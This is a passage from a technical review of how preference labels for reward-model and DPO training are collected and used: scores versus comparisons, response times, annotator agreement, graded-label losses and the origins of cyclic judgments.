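Developers have mostly avoided asking for numbers because they expect the numbers to be noisy. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this expectation in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, using seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small jobs for pay. For each task, they randomly assigned 100 people either to give a number for each item or to say which of two items had the larger number. They then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors.

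| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
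| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Taglines and search results have no correct answer, so for those tasks "error" means how often people disagreed. Comparing was faster and more accurate than scoring in every task. This is surprising if a comparison is just two scores with some information thrown away. Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare two things by first scoring each one.

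A single comparison still carries less information than a score, so lower noise doesn't automatically make comparisons the better choice. For $d$ items and $n$ judgments, the best possible average squared error from scores is $d\sigma_c^2/n$, where $\sigma_c$ is the noise in a score. The error from comparisons that follow Thurstone's model is also proportional to $d/n$, but the constant depends on the noise in a comparison and on how widely the items differ. Collecting more data therefore doesn't change which method is more accurate. Comparisons are more accurate only if their noise is low enough relative to that of scores. The theory gives only loose limits on that threshold, so Shah and colleagues recommend a small trial of both methods on questions with known answers.

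These results are compatible with Whitfill and Slocum's. Shah and colleagues can recover the distances between items from comparisons because they assume equal noise for every pair, which is the assumption in dispute. Their scorers also rated items one at a time, whereas a labeler who sets a price sees two answers together and prices the difference, which should avoid some of the calibration problems. A developer who only needs to know which answer is better has good reason to ask just that. Prices are noisier, but they are worth collecting when training has to trade quality on one prompt against quality on another.

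### Why strong preferences are quick

Response time might reveal the strength of a preference without an extra question. The usual theory is the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978. In this model, a person choosing between A and B accumulates evidence in small, noisy steps. The total starts at zero and drifts at a rate $v$, which is positive if A is better. The person picks A when the total reaches a barrier at $a$, and B when it reaches $-a$. A strong preference means a steep drift, so the total reaches the preferred option's barrier quickly and seldom hits the other one. A cautious person has a higher barrier, so they decide more slowly and more consistently.

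Score the choice $C$ as $+1$ for A and $-1$ for B, and let $T$ be the decision time. The model then gives

$$P(A)=\sigma(2av), \qquad E[C]=\tanh(av), \qquad E[T]=\frac{a\tanh(av)}{v} .$$

The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with a reward gap of $2av$. Dividing the second by the third gives

$$\frac{v}{a}=\frac{E[C]}{E[T]},$$

so the drift, in units of the barrier, is the average choice divided by the average time. Consistent and fast choices imply a strong preference.

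*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that response times add the most information when preferences are strong. Its example is an online shop whose customers skip nearly every product. Their choices are almost all the same, but they skip products they hate faster than products they find dull. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) gives formulas for the precision of estimates with and without response times. The last column below applies these formulas to a single pair that people compare repeatedly, with the barrier at 1.

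| Drift | Better answer wins | Average time | Comparisons needed without times, for each one with times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 | 6.8 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 | 186 |

Between a drift of 2 and a drift of 4, the choices barely change but the average time halves.

Reward models rarely see the same pair twice, so a developer has to predict the average time for each pair from other pairs, and mistakes in that prediction can spoil the estimated rewards. Sawarni and colleagues designed a loss that tolerates such mistakes. With $\hat t$ as the predicted time, $\hat r$ as a rough first estimate of the gap and $r$ as the estimate being trained, it is

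$$\bigl(C - T\hat r - \hat t\,(r-\hat r)\bigr)^2 .$$

The predicted time $\hat t$ multiplies only the difference between the two estimates of the gap, so an error in $\hat t$ has little effect when the first estimate is close. Sawarni and colleagues prove that for linear reward models, the error from using choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the error of their method does not.

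The researchers tested the method on synthetic data and on Pick-a-Pic, a collection of about 500,000 images made from text prompts. It recovered the rewards more accurately than the ordinary loss. But the researchers simulated both the choices and the response times from the drift-diffusion model, using an existing reward model to supply the "true" values. The result shows that the method works if people behave as the drift-diffusion model assumes.

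### Times from a divided group

The ratio of average choice to average time fails for the group from the 60/40 example. If A's supporters have a drift of 1 and B's supporters a drift of −4, with the barrier at 1, the pooled ratio is +0.10, which still favours A. This happens because the ratio weights people by how long they take, and B's supporters decide three times as fast.

Echenique and colleagues' 2026 estimator corrects this by giving more weight to fast choices. In the example, a choice made at time 0.2 counts 4.0, one made at time 0.5 counts 1.0, and one made at time 1 counts 0.16. These weights make each person's expected contribution equal their drift, so the group average is −1.0, the correct value. The method needs only one choice from each person and no record of who they are.

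This method requires everyone to have the same barrier. Each person's ratio of choice to time gives $v/a$, so someone half as cautious as the rest appears to have preferences twice as strong. The comparability problem therefore remains, but the assumption needed is about caution instead of units. Echenique and colleagues discuss possible adjustments for differing barriers.

Another test of the estimator used 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. The target was the average of the preferences fitted to each person separately. The estimate that used response times pointed in nearly the same direction as the target, with a cosine similarity of 0.998, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for choices alone. The improvement is real but tiny, and there were only two numbers to estimate.

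In *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) give a method for using response times that covers both the drift-diffusion model and other models of decision-making. In *Time will tell* (2018), Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer let evidence drift towards the better option at a rate that need not measure how much better it is.

### Adapting to a new person

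Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, used response times to help predict people's choices. They gave a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, a few of one person's past comparisons and had it predict that person's next choice without further training. They prove that a simple one-layer transformer can't always do this correctly from choices alone for people unlike those in its training data, even with unlimited examples. Adding response times removes this limitation.

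The theorem is about what this simple, one-layer transformer can represent. Gölz and colleagues note that, under the Bradley-Terry model, an unlimited number of choices from one person would be enough to determine how strong that person's preferences are. The transformer fails because the average choice is a nonlinear function of the person's preferences, and its single layer can apply only a fixed linear correction. Dividing the average choice by the average response time makes the relationship linear.

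In simulations, adding response times raised the accuracy of GPT-2, an older language model with 124 million parameters, from 69.4% to 87.5% for people unlike those in training. For people like those in training, accuracy fell slightly, from 92.5% to 90.5%. In real data from 42 people who chose between gambles on snack foods, response times raised accuracy for new people from 63.1% to 70.5%, with 16 past choices to learn from.

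### Reading time and other confounds

People choosing a snack take a few seconds and spend most of that time deciding, but people comparing two long answers spend most of their time reading, so a few seconds of hesitation would be hard to detect. At 240 words a minute, two 300-word answers take two and a half minutes to read, and two 100-word answers take 50 seconds. Sawarni and colleagues note that researchers often treat the time spent taking in the options as constant for images, but that for text it may vary with what is being read.

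Annotators also differ in speed and attention. An annotator who takes a break during a comparison appears to have a weak preference, while one who clicks without reading appears to have a very strong one. The second error is worse, because a method that trusts fast choices will give those random labels the most influence. Even a careful annotator's speed may reflect how easy a flaw is to spot, since a spelling mistake is visible at once but dangerous medical advice may take a minute to recognize.

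Kaufmann and colleagues' method, ResponseRank, tries to limit these problems by comparing times only within groups, such as the choices of a single annotator, so that a slow reader's times aren't compared with a fast reader's. It ranks the choices in each group from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give the faster ones larger gaps, without converting seconds into units of reward. In simulations with annotators of different speeds, it matched the Bradley-Terry model with 61 to 83% of the data.

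The method did poorly with real response times in the one test here that used people's comparisons of language model answers. Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, a dataset of such comparisons by 227 crowdworkers. They grouped the response times by annotator and by text length, and concluded that response time was not a useful signal of preference strength in this dataset. The workers also had to rate strength, judge several qualities and justify their choices, which probably obscured any link between response time and strength. A cleaner test would record the moment of choice before asking anything else. So far, the evidence that response times reveal strength comes from simulations and from quick choices about food and money.

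### Agreement as a substitute for strength

MultiPref has four judgments of each pair, so Kaufmann and colleagues could also rank pairs by how much the annotators agreed. On RewardBench 2, a test with prompts unlike those in training, the reward model trained on these rankings scored 3.0 percentage points higher than the Bradley-Terry baseline, and it matched the baseline's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. Rankings based on annotators' stated preference strength ("slight" or "clear") gained only 0.6 points, which could easily be due to chance.

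Agreement measures how reliable a label is, so the result doesn't show that it measures strength better than people's own reports do. All four annotators will reject the spelling mistake, and the 60/40 group will look mildly divided however strongly the minority feels. Emphasising unanimous pairs gives more weight to labels that are likely to be correct, and this alone could produce the gain. The stated labels were also at a disadvantage because they had only two levels and were unevenly distributed, which left fewer useful rankings. The 30% reduction in pairs came from data with four judgments per pair, so it wouldn't reduce the number of judgments for a developer who would otherwise collect one per pair.

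Disagreement between annotators is also an unreliable sign of weak preferences. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) sorted the reasons annotators disagree into ten categories and found that most disagreements came from causes such as unclear requests and differing tastes in style, rather than from simple noise. If a request is ambiguous, two annotators may strongly prefer the answer that fits one reading while two others strongly prefer the answer that fits another, which produces a tied vote even though none of them is indifferent.

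Where each pair has only one label, some developers use agreement among reward models instead. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same comparisons in different random orders. They measured the strength of each preference by subtracting the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's and averaging the result across the models. In one pair, a refusal to reveal a singer's home address scored 9.16 higher on average than an answer that supplied one. For about a quarter of the training pairs, the average was negative, meaning that the models on average preferred the answer the annotator had rejected. Liu and colleagues cited the ten models' scores as evidence that close pairs are common.

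To check the measure, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label the validation pairs. It agreed with the original labels on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest average gaps, 54.4% of those with gaps near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. Reversing the labels on the fifth of training pairs with the lowest gaps also made those pairs more useful for training. The average gap is therefore good at finding wrong labels, but this again concerns how reliable the labels are, and GPT-4 wasn't asked how much better the winning answer was. The ten models also learned from the same winners and losers, so their average can't contain more information about strength than those choices did, apart from what the underlying language model had already learned about which mistakes matter.

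## How are graded preference labels used in training?

A graded label records which answer an annotator prefers and by how much, for example "slightly better" or "much better". The degree is easier to collect than to use, because the Bradley-Terry loss has no term for it. Developers have therefore had to decide how "much better" should affect the gap between the two answers' rewards. Their solutions differ so much that two reward models trained on the same graded labels can disagree about which answer is better.

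### Collecting degrees of preference

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes how NVIDIA collected graded labels for a public dataset. Annotators rated each of two answers on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness and other qualities. Then they said which answer was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better, which gives six possible verdicts. The researchers did not offer a tie option because they wanted to stop annotators from avoiding a choice and make them look closely at small differences. A seventh option, "neither response is valid", was for pairs so bad that picking a winner would be pointless, and the researchers excluded those judgments.

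Three to five annotators judged each pair. Agreement on the raw labels was moderate, at 0.489 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers converted the verdicts to numbers from −3 to 3, kept the three most similar judgments of each pair, and rounded their average to a whole number. They dropped the 10% of pairs where those three judgments were more than two points apart. Agreement rose to 0.843, but much of that rise comes from the selection itself, since keeping the most similar judgments makes any group of annotators look more consistent.

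The researchers also discarded the 22% of remaining pairs whose average rating rounded to zero, which left 7,118 pairs. No annotator had called any of the discarded pairs a tie. Given the limit on disagreement, the average could round to zero only if all three annotators said "slightly better" and one of them picked a different winner from the other two. Forcing a choice therefore turned ties into narrow majorities, which the researchers then treated as ties and dropped.

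The comparisons picked up differences that the ratings missed. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still leaned consistently towards one in 45.5% of pairs. Otherwise the two kinds of judgment matched closely, with a correlation of 0.90 between the graded preference and the difference in ratings. This correlation is less impressive because annotators had rated both answers just before comparing them.

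### Four losses for the same label

Let $d$ be the preferred answer's reward minus the other answer's reward. The plain Bradley-Terry loss is $-\log\sigma(d)$, regardless of how strongly the answer was preferred. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compare three common ways of modifying this loss with one of their own.

Meta's Llama 2 developers subtracted a margin $m$ from the reward difference $d$, giving the loss $-\log\sigma(d-m)$. They tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better". Wang and colleagues instead multiplied the loss by the preference strength, giving $-m\log\sigma(d)$ with $m$ equal to 3, 2 or 1, so a "much better" pair counts as if it appeared in the data three times.

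Other developers use soft labels. They translate each degree into a probability $p$ that the preferred answer really is better, such as 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 or 0.65, and use

$$-p\log\sigma(d)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-d) .$$

This treats a weak preference as an unreliable one, although the two are different things.

Afsharrad and colleagues propose an ordered logit, a standard statistical model for ordered categories. An annotator feels the difference $d$ plus logistic noise and reports the degree whose band it falls in. With thresholds $\zeta_1<\zeta_2<\zeta_3$ and their negatives on the other side, the probabilities are

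$$P(\text{slightly better})=\sigma(\zeta_2-d)-\sigma(\zeta_1-d),$$

$$P(\text{better})=\sigma(\zeta_3-d)-\sigma(\zeta_2-d),\qquad P(\text{much better})=\sigma(d-\zeta_3),$$

and a felt difference between $-\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_1$ is a tie. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the reported degree. Training estimates the thresholds together with the scores, so nobody has to choose them by hand.

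The Rao-Kupper model has a single threshold $\alpha$ on each side. A wins with probability $\sigma(d-\alpha)$, B wins with probability $\sigma(-d-\alpha)$, and they tie with the remaining probability.

The formula for "much better" is also the margin loss, with $\zeta_3$ as the margin, but the formulas for the lower degrees differ from it. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that $\sigma(d-m)$ is the chance that the felt difference exceeds $m$, not the chance that an annotator reports a particular degree. A huge difference exceeds the margin for "slightly better", but an annotator wouldn't label it that way.

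The table compares the losses for a "much better" label. The last column shows the gap in A's favour that each loss would produce for the divided group from the previous section. The group now gives graded labels, with 60% of annotators calling A slightly better and 40% calling B much better.

| Loss | Value at a gap of 1 | Gap with the lowest loss | Gap learned from the divided group |
|---|---|---|---|
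| Plain | 0.31 | None | +0.41 |
| Margin of 3 (1 for "slightly") | 2.13 | None | +0.40 |
| Scaled by 3 (1 for "slightly") | 0.94 | None | −0.69 |
| Soft label of 0.95 (0.75 for "slightly") | 0.36 | 2.94 | −0.12 |
| Ordered logit, thresholds 0, 1 and 2 | 1.31 | None | −0.72 |

For "much better", only the soft label sets a finite target for the reward gap, at $\log(0.95/0.05)$. The plain, margin and scaled losses keep falling as the gap widens, whatever the degree of preference. The ordered logit loss also keeps falling for its top degree, but for each lower degree it is lowest when the gap is in the middle of that degree's band. With the thresholds in the table, the loss for "better" is lowest at a gap of 1.5 and rises beyond that.

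The margin hardly changes the result for the divided group because the size of a label's gradient with respect to the gap, $\sigma(m-d)$, can never exceed 1. At a gap of zero, it is 0.95 for a vote with a margin of 3 and 0.73 for a vote with a margin of 1. Each vote for B then counts 1.3 times as much as a vote for A, but A has 1.5 times as many votes, so A still wins. Scaling instead makes each vote for B count three times as much, so B wins.

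Margins have more effect than scaling when the labels don't conflict. At a reward gap of 4, the loss gradient for a "much better" label still has a magnitude of 0.27 with a margin of 3, compared with 0.05 with scaling. So a margin mainly widens the reward gaps for strong preferences, while scaling mainly determines which preferences the reward model satisfies when it can't satisfy all of them.

### Early results with margins and scaling

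*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) reports that the margin made Llama 2's helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on pairs whose answers were clearly different. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because its improvements diminished once the developers had more data, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*.

Other gains from margins were small too. In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, Qin, Feng and Yang (2024) had GPT-4 grade comparisons from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and trained a reward model with the grades as margins. Accuracy rose from 60.8% to 61.7% on the ordinary test set and from 64.3% to 65.6% on the pairs GPT-4 had graded.

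Wang and colleagues compared the plain, margin and scaled losses on the same data, using Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the starting model. These are their scores on RewardBench, which counts how often a reward model scores the better answer higher:

| Starting point | Plain | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| The language model itself | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| A model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |

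Scaling the loss gave the best result both times. After a further adjustment to its weights, the best of these models scored 94.1 and led the RewardBench leaderboard in October 2024. But the model trained only to predict helpfulness ratings had already scored 93.0. Training it further with the plain loss lowered that score slightly, and the margin loss left it unchanged. Wang and colleagues conclude that ratings and comparisons work about equally well, as long as the loss uses the degree of preference.

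RewardBench ignores the size of the gap, so a reward model could learn preference strength perfectly without scoring any higher. The final language model matters more, and there the degrees of preference made no visible difference. Wang and colleagues used all three losses in DPO. On Arena-Hard, the plain loss scored 52.8, the margin loss 52.6 and the scaled loss 52.9, with 95% intervals of nearly three points either way. All three scores were below the 55.7 of the model they started from. On AlpacaEval, which also uses an AI judge, the scores were 40.4, 41.1 and 41.0, with standard errors of about 1.7. Wang and colleagues say that scaled DPO performed best, but the differences are too small to show which is best.

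The training method mattered far more. Reinforcement learning with the REINFORCE algorithm and the best reward model brought the same language model to 85.0 on Arena-Hard, though its answers also became about a quarter longer.

### Learning the thresholds

Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models from three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using HelpSteer2 and its successor HelpSteer3. They tested each reward model on RewardBench and a similar test called RM-Bench, which gave 12 comparisons between methods. The ordered logit with symmetric thresholds had the best average score in seven of them. The next table averages each method's scores over all 12.

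| Loss | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Ordered logit, symmetric thresholds | 71.1% |
| Scaled | 69.4% |
| Margin | 69.1% |
| All-threshold | 68.0% |
| Ordered logit, asymmetric thresholds | 67.6% |
| Soft label | 66.8% |

The all-threshold loss treats each threshold as a separate yes-or-no question and adds up the losses. Like the asymmetric ordered logit, it learns its thresholds from the data, and both did worse on average than scaling or a fixed margin. Learning the thresholds therefore does not by itself explain the best method's lead. The asymmetric version can represent everything the symmetric one can, so its poor results must come from how it trains. Each result comes from a single random seed, and a lead of two points could shrink with more seeds.

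Afsharrad and colleagues take the success of symmetric thresholds as a sign that human preferences are symmetric. A more mundane reason to expect symmetry is that the order of the two answers is usually arbitrary, so only a bias towards one position would break it. HelpSteer2's annotators preferred the second answer slightly more often than the first (41.6% to 36.5%), but Wang and colleagues note that stronger models may have written more of the second answers.

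An ordered logit can also predict the degree of preference, which tests more directly whether it has learned preference strength. On 448 test pairs from HelpSteer2, the symmetric version predicted the exact degree 29.7% of the time, out of seven possibilities including a tie, and came within one level 72.5% of the time. Based on the label shares that Wang and colleagues report, a model that always predicted a tie would be exactly right about 22% of the time and within one level about 55% of the time. The reward model has learned something about degree, but not much. It did better on validation data from HelpSteer3, where it was exactly right about 55% of the time and within one level about 85% of the time.

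For comparison, Afsharrad and colleagues took reward models trained with the margin, scaled and soft-label losses and fitted thresholds to their reward gaps afterwards. The best model got 16.1% of labels exactly right and 48.7% within one level. The paper concludes that the thresholds must be learned during training. But all three models did worse than always predicting a tie, which suggests that thresholds fitted on training pairs simply didn't suit the gaps on new pairs. A developer could fit them on held-out pairs instead.

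Another experiment by Afsharrad and colleagues casts some doubt on how much the exact degree of preference matters. They moved labels up or down by one level in up to 100% of the training pairs, and the average RewardBench score stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. They present this as robustness and say that the thresholds absorb the shift. It also means that a reward model can do well on RewardBench even if its training labels don't accurately record whether an annotator chose "better" or "slightly better".

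### Errors on different scales

Afsharrad and colleagues measured how often reward models scored the worse answer higher on RewardBench pairs, and by how much. A plain Bradley-Terry model got 433 pairs wrong, by 3.83 points on average. The symmetric ordered logit model got 282 wrong, by 0.50 points on average, which is 87% less, and never by more than about 2.5. The researchers infer that its mistakes are low-confidence ones on ambiguous pairs.

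That inference is valid only if the two sets of scores are on the same scale, and they aren't. Dividing every score of the plain model by eight would cut its average error by 87% without changing any rankings. Reward models differ widely in scale. For example, the best one in *HelpSteer2-Preference* gave RewardBench answers scores from −33.5 to 2.7.

The ordered logit's scores are small partly by design. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every training pair falls in the right band, multiplying all the scores and thresholds by the same number above 1 lowers the loss, so training would keep increasing them without limit. To prevent this, they add a penalty on large thresholds, which also keeps the scores small. In the models they trained on HelpSteer3 with this penalty, preferred answers in the validation data typically scored between 0 and 2 and rejected ones between −2 and −1. The typical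 gap is therefore between 1 and 4, so a wrong ranking with a gap of 2.5 is as confident as many of the model's correct ones.

Dividing each model's average error by its average gap on the pairs it ranks correctly would give a fairer comparison. The number of mistakes doesn't depend on scale, so its fall of 35% is better evidence for the ordered logit. The smaller scale could still help a developer who trains a policy without adjusting the penalty constant $\beta$, but dividing the scores would also help.

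### Comparing two preferences

Annotators who agree on a winner may still mean different things by "much better". Chittepu and colleagues avoid this problem by showing a judge two preferences, A over B and C over D, and asking which winner leads by more. The idea comes from MACBETH, a 1994 decision analysis method that builds numerical scales from judgments about differences.

The gap on the weaker preference then serves as the margin for the stronger one:

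$$-\log\sigma(d_{\text{strong}}-d_{\text{weak}}) .$$

Training treats $d_{\text{weak}}$ as a fixed number, because otherwise the easiest way to lower the loss would be to reverse the weaker preference. DPO-PoP, the version for DPO, also limits the margin to between zero and a maximum, and computes it with a slowly updated copy of the policy to keep it stable.

The two preferences being compared can belong to different prompts. Whitfill and Slocum showed that choices between answers to the same prompt can't reveal whether a better medical answer matters more than a better poem. A judge who compares the two preferences answers that question directly, without naming a price. The answer gives only an order, though, and finding out how much more the medical answer matters would take many such judgments.

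In their main experiment, Chittepu and colleagues took the judgments from UltraFeedback's scores and counted the preference with the larger score difference as stronger. They trained Llama-3.2-3B and used UltraRM, a larger reward model, to compare its answers with those of a model trained with plain DPO. They have not yet tried this with judgments from people.

| Training | Accuracy on test pairs | Win rate against plain DPO |
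|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2% | – |
| Margin of 1 for every pair | 71.2% | 54.9% |
| Score difference as margin | 71.9% | 61.3% |
| Loss scaled by score difference | 72.1% | 53.7% |
| DPO-PoP, random pairs of preferences | 71.1% | 62.4% |
| DPO-PoP, each preference the stronger one equally often | 80.0% | 57.8% |

The constant margin is a useful control because it contains no information about preference strength. It gains 5 points over an even split, while a margin based on the score difference gains 11, so information about strength seems to help. Margins also beat scaling, the opposite of the result for the HelpSteer2 reward models.

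The version with the highest accuracy didn't write the best answers. Chittepu and colleagues found that it had learned to get weak preferences right while getting more strong ones wrong. When preferences are paired at random, a strong one is usually the stronger of its pair and a weak one seldom is, so training concentrates on the strong ones. Meta discarded pairs of similar answers when training Llama 3, which is a more extreme form of the same approach.

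UltraRM's judgments may be unreliable here because it was trained on UltraFeedback, which also supplied the labels. They matched GPT-4.1-mini's on only 69% of 512 prompts. On AlpacaEval, which uses a different judge, the ranking was similar but the differences were smaller. DPO-PoP with random pairs scored 14.2%, the score-difference margin 12.4%, and plain DPO 11.7%.

In a more realistic test, GPT-4.1-mini judged a set of 5,000 preferences. DPO-PoP won 62.2% of comparisons with plain DPO, and the score-difference margin won 56.9%. These two methods were too close to separate on AlpacaEval, and all the methods did about equally well on RewardBench.

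### Ratings as extra information

Some datasets, UltraFeedback among them, give each answer a numerical rating as well as naming a winner. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, add the difference between the two ratings, $g$, to DPO in two ways. With $d$ as the implicit reward gap, the losses are

$$\text{RDPO: } -\log\sigma\!\left(d-\frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\,g\right),\qquad \text{ML-RDPO: } -\log\sigma(d)+\frac{(g-d)^2}{2V} .$$

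The constants $\beta_1$ and $V$ say how far to trust the ratings, and smaller values mean more trust.

RDPO is a margin loss, but its margin has a clear meaning because each answer has its own rating, regardless of which answer won. If the choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, RDPO learns a reward gap equal to the one that generated the choices plus $\beta/\beta_1$ times the rating gap. Viano and colleagues set both $\beta$ and $\beta_1$ to 0.1, which would double every reward gap if the ratings were perfect, since the two gaps would then be equal. Some of RDPO's advantage over DPO at the same $\beta$ may therefore come simply from the policy moving further from the reference model.

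ML-RDPO's squared term gives the model's reward gap a finite target, the rating gap. At $V=0.01$, the value the researchers used, missing that target by 0.01 produces a gradient as large as the choice term's maximum. The method is then almost pure regression on ratings, and which response was preferred has little effect.

In theory, the ratings allow a much tighter bound on error, much as response times did in Sawarni and colleagues' proof. For known methods that learn only from choices, the bound grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, but with accurate ratings it grows only polynomially.

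The experimental results were more mixed. Viano and colleagues trained three language models and tested each on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge. RDPO was the best of nine methods in three of the six tests and ML-RDPO in two. When the researchers swapped the two answers' ratings in up to 30% of pairs, RDPO was almost unaffected at a moderate level of trust in the ratings ($\beta_1 = 1/10$) but quickly got worse at $\beta_1 = 1/40$. ML-RDPO can also use pairs without ratings, and it still beat DPO when only half the pairs had them. All the ratings came from AI models, so the swaps are only a substitute for real human error.

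*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) puts the degrees into the reward model's output instead. For each answer, the reward model gives a probability to every rating from 1 to 9, read off from how likely the underlying language model is to write each digit. The predicted chance that A beats B is the chance that a rating drawn for A is higher than one drawn for B:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\sum_{s=1}^{9}p_A(s)\sum_{t<s}p_B(t) .$$

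If A is equally likely to score 7 or 8, and B 6 or 7, A wins with probability 0.75 and they tie at 7 with probability 0.25. Training uses only pairs with a winner, so it lowers the probability of a tie as well as that of a loss.

Ordinal ratings alone improved little on a margin. In a test on role-playing conversations, the overall score was 66.3 for a plain Bradley-Terry model, 67.9 with a margin and 68.1 with the ordinal ratings. The larger gain, to 70.2, came from labelling each answer as good, normal or bad and training the model to put its ratings in the matching third of the scale. Most of the overall score depended on picking out good and bad answers, which favoured these labels. However, the labels also show whether an answer is good or bad in itself, which a graded comparison cannot do, because A can be much better than B when both are bad.

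### Prompts with noisier judgments

A single set of margins assumes that judgments are equally noisy on every prompt. Khorasani and colleagues drop this assumption and give each prompt $y$ its own noise scale $q(y)$. The margin can then go in one of two places:

$$\frac{d}{q(y)}-m \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{d-m}{q(y)} .$$

On a noisy prompt, the left version requires a wider gap to meet the margin. The right version, which the researchers developed further, keeps the required gap the same but makes the loss less sensitive to missing it.

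The noise scale is hard to learn. For the version on the right, Khorasani and colleagues prove that $q(y)$ cannot be recovered from one pair of different answers, even if the model's inputs to the sigmoid are known exactly. Recovering it takes several comparisons on the same prompt whose margins don't add up consistently, such as margins of 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C, and 1 instead of 2 for A over C. In their HelpSteer3 training data, 12 of the 22,756 prompts met this condition, and none did in HelpSteer2.

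They therefore estimate the scale indirectly. Five preliminary policies, each trained on four-fifths of the prompts, predict the gaps on the prompts they haven't seen. A small network then learns which kinds of prompt have gaps that fall short of their margins, and gives those prompts a larger scale, between one half and two. The researchers don't call the result a measurement of annotators' noise, because it would also reflect anything else that caused errors in the preliminary policies.

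They tested several combinations on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 800 prompts from HelpSteer3, using a reward model as the judge. SimPO, in the table below, is an existing method that divides each answer's log-probability by its length and uses neither degrees nor a reference model.

| Method | Uses degrees | Adjusts for length | Learned noise scale | Win rate against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margins alone | Yes | No | No | 54.8% |
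| Margins and scale | Yes | No | Yes | 55.8% |
| SimPO | No | Yes | No | 58.9% |
| Margins and length | Yes | Yes | No | 56.6% |
| All three | Yes | Yes | Yes | 65.3% |

Margins alone helped a little here, but made no clear difference on a smaller model with a billion parameters (50.6%). The full method did much better than any of its parts. It also scored highest on AlpacaEval, at 21.6%, compared with 16.4% for DPO and 17.8% for the same method without the learned scale. But the table has no result for the full method without the degrees, so we can't tell how much they contributed to the 65.3%. The results also come from a single random seed, and the preliminary policies used extra computation that DPO didn't have.

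Khorasani and colleagues also tested whether the strength of preference that some annotators report predicts whether another annotator will agree with them. Using individual judgments from HelpSteer3, they held out one annotator's judgment and looked at pairs where the remaining annotators agreed on the winner. When the remaining annotators' average strength was at most 1.5, which is between "slightly better" and "better", the held-out annotator agreed with them 96.4% of the time. When it was above 1.5, the held-out annotator agreed in all 3,929 cases.

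Perfect agreement among nearly 4,000 human judgments is suspicious. HelpSteer2 removed pairs whose judgments were more than two points apart. If HelpSteer3 did the same, a dissenting vote could remain only alongside two votes of "slightly better", since "better" and "slightly worse" are already three points apart. The filter alone would then produce the perfect agreement, and only judgments from before the filtering could show whether one annotator's strong preference predicts that another will make the same choice.

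## Where do cyclic judgments come from, and how can they be told from noise?

Nearly all the models described so far, including those for ties and graded labels, give each answer a single score, so they can't represent intransitive preferences. Cycles do appear in preference data, but finding one is weak evidence of intransitive preferences, because even a judge who has a clear order of preference will produce some cycles by not voting the same way every time.

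### Cycles in votes and cycles in probabilities

If one annotator prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A, their three votes form a cycle. Votes from three other annotators might form an ordinary ranking. But collecting more votes won't remove the cycle if most annotators prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A.

The psychologist Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, counted one option as preferred to another only if people chose it more than half the time. Transitivity then becomes a condition on probabilities, called weak stochastic transitivity:

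$$P(A \text{ beats } B)\ge\tfrac12 \;\text{ and }\; P(B \text{ beats } C)\ge\tfrac12 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; P(A \text{ beats } C)\ge\tfrac12 .$$

Strong stochastic transitivity, which the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models both imply, requires A to beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. The judges in the first section who chose A over B 60% of the time, B over C 60% and A over C only 55% meet the weak condition but not the strong one.

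### How many cycles noise produces

Let $p$ be the chance that A beats B, $q$ the chance that B beats C, and $r$ the chance that A beats C. If the three votes are independent, they form a cycle with probability

$$p\,q\,(1-r)+(1-p)(1-q)\,r .$$

The two terms are the two directions in which a cycle can run. This is the result for judges who follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly:

| A beats B, and B beats C | A beats C | Cyclic triples of votes |
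|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
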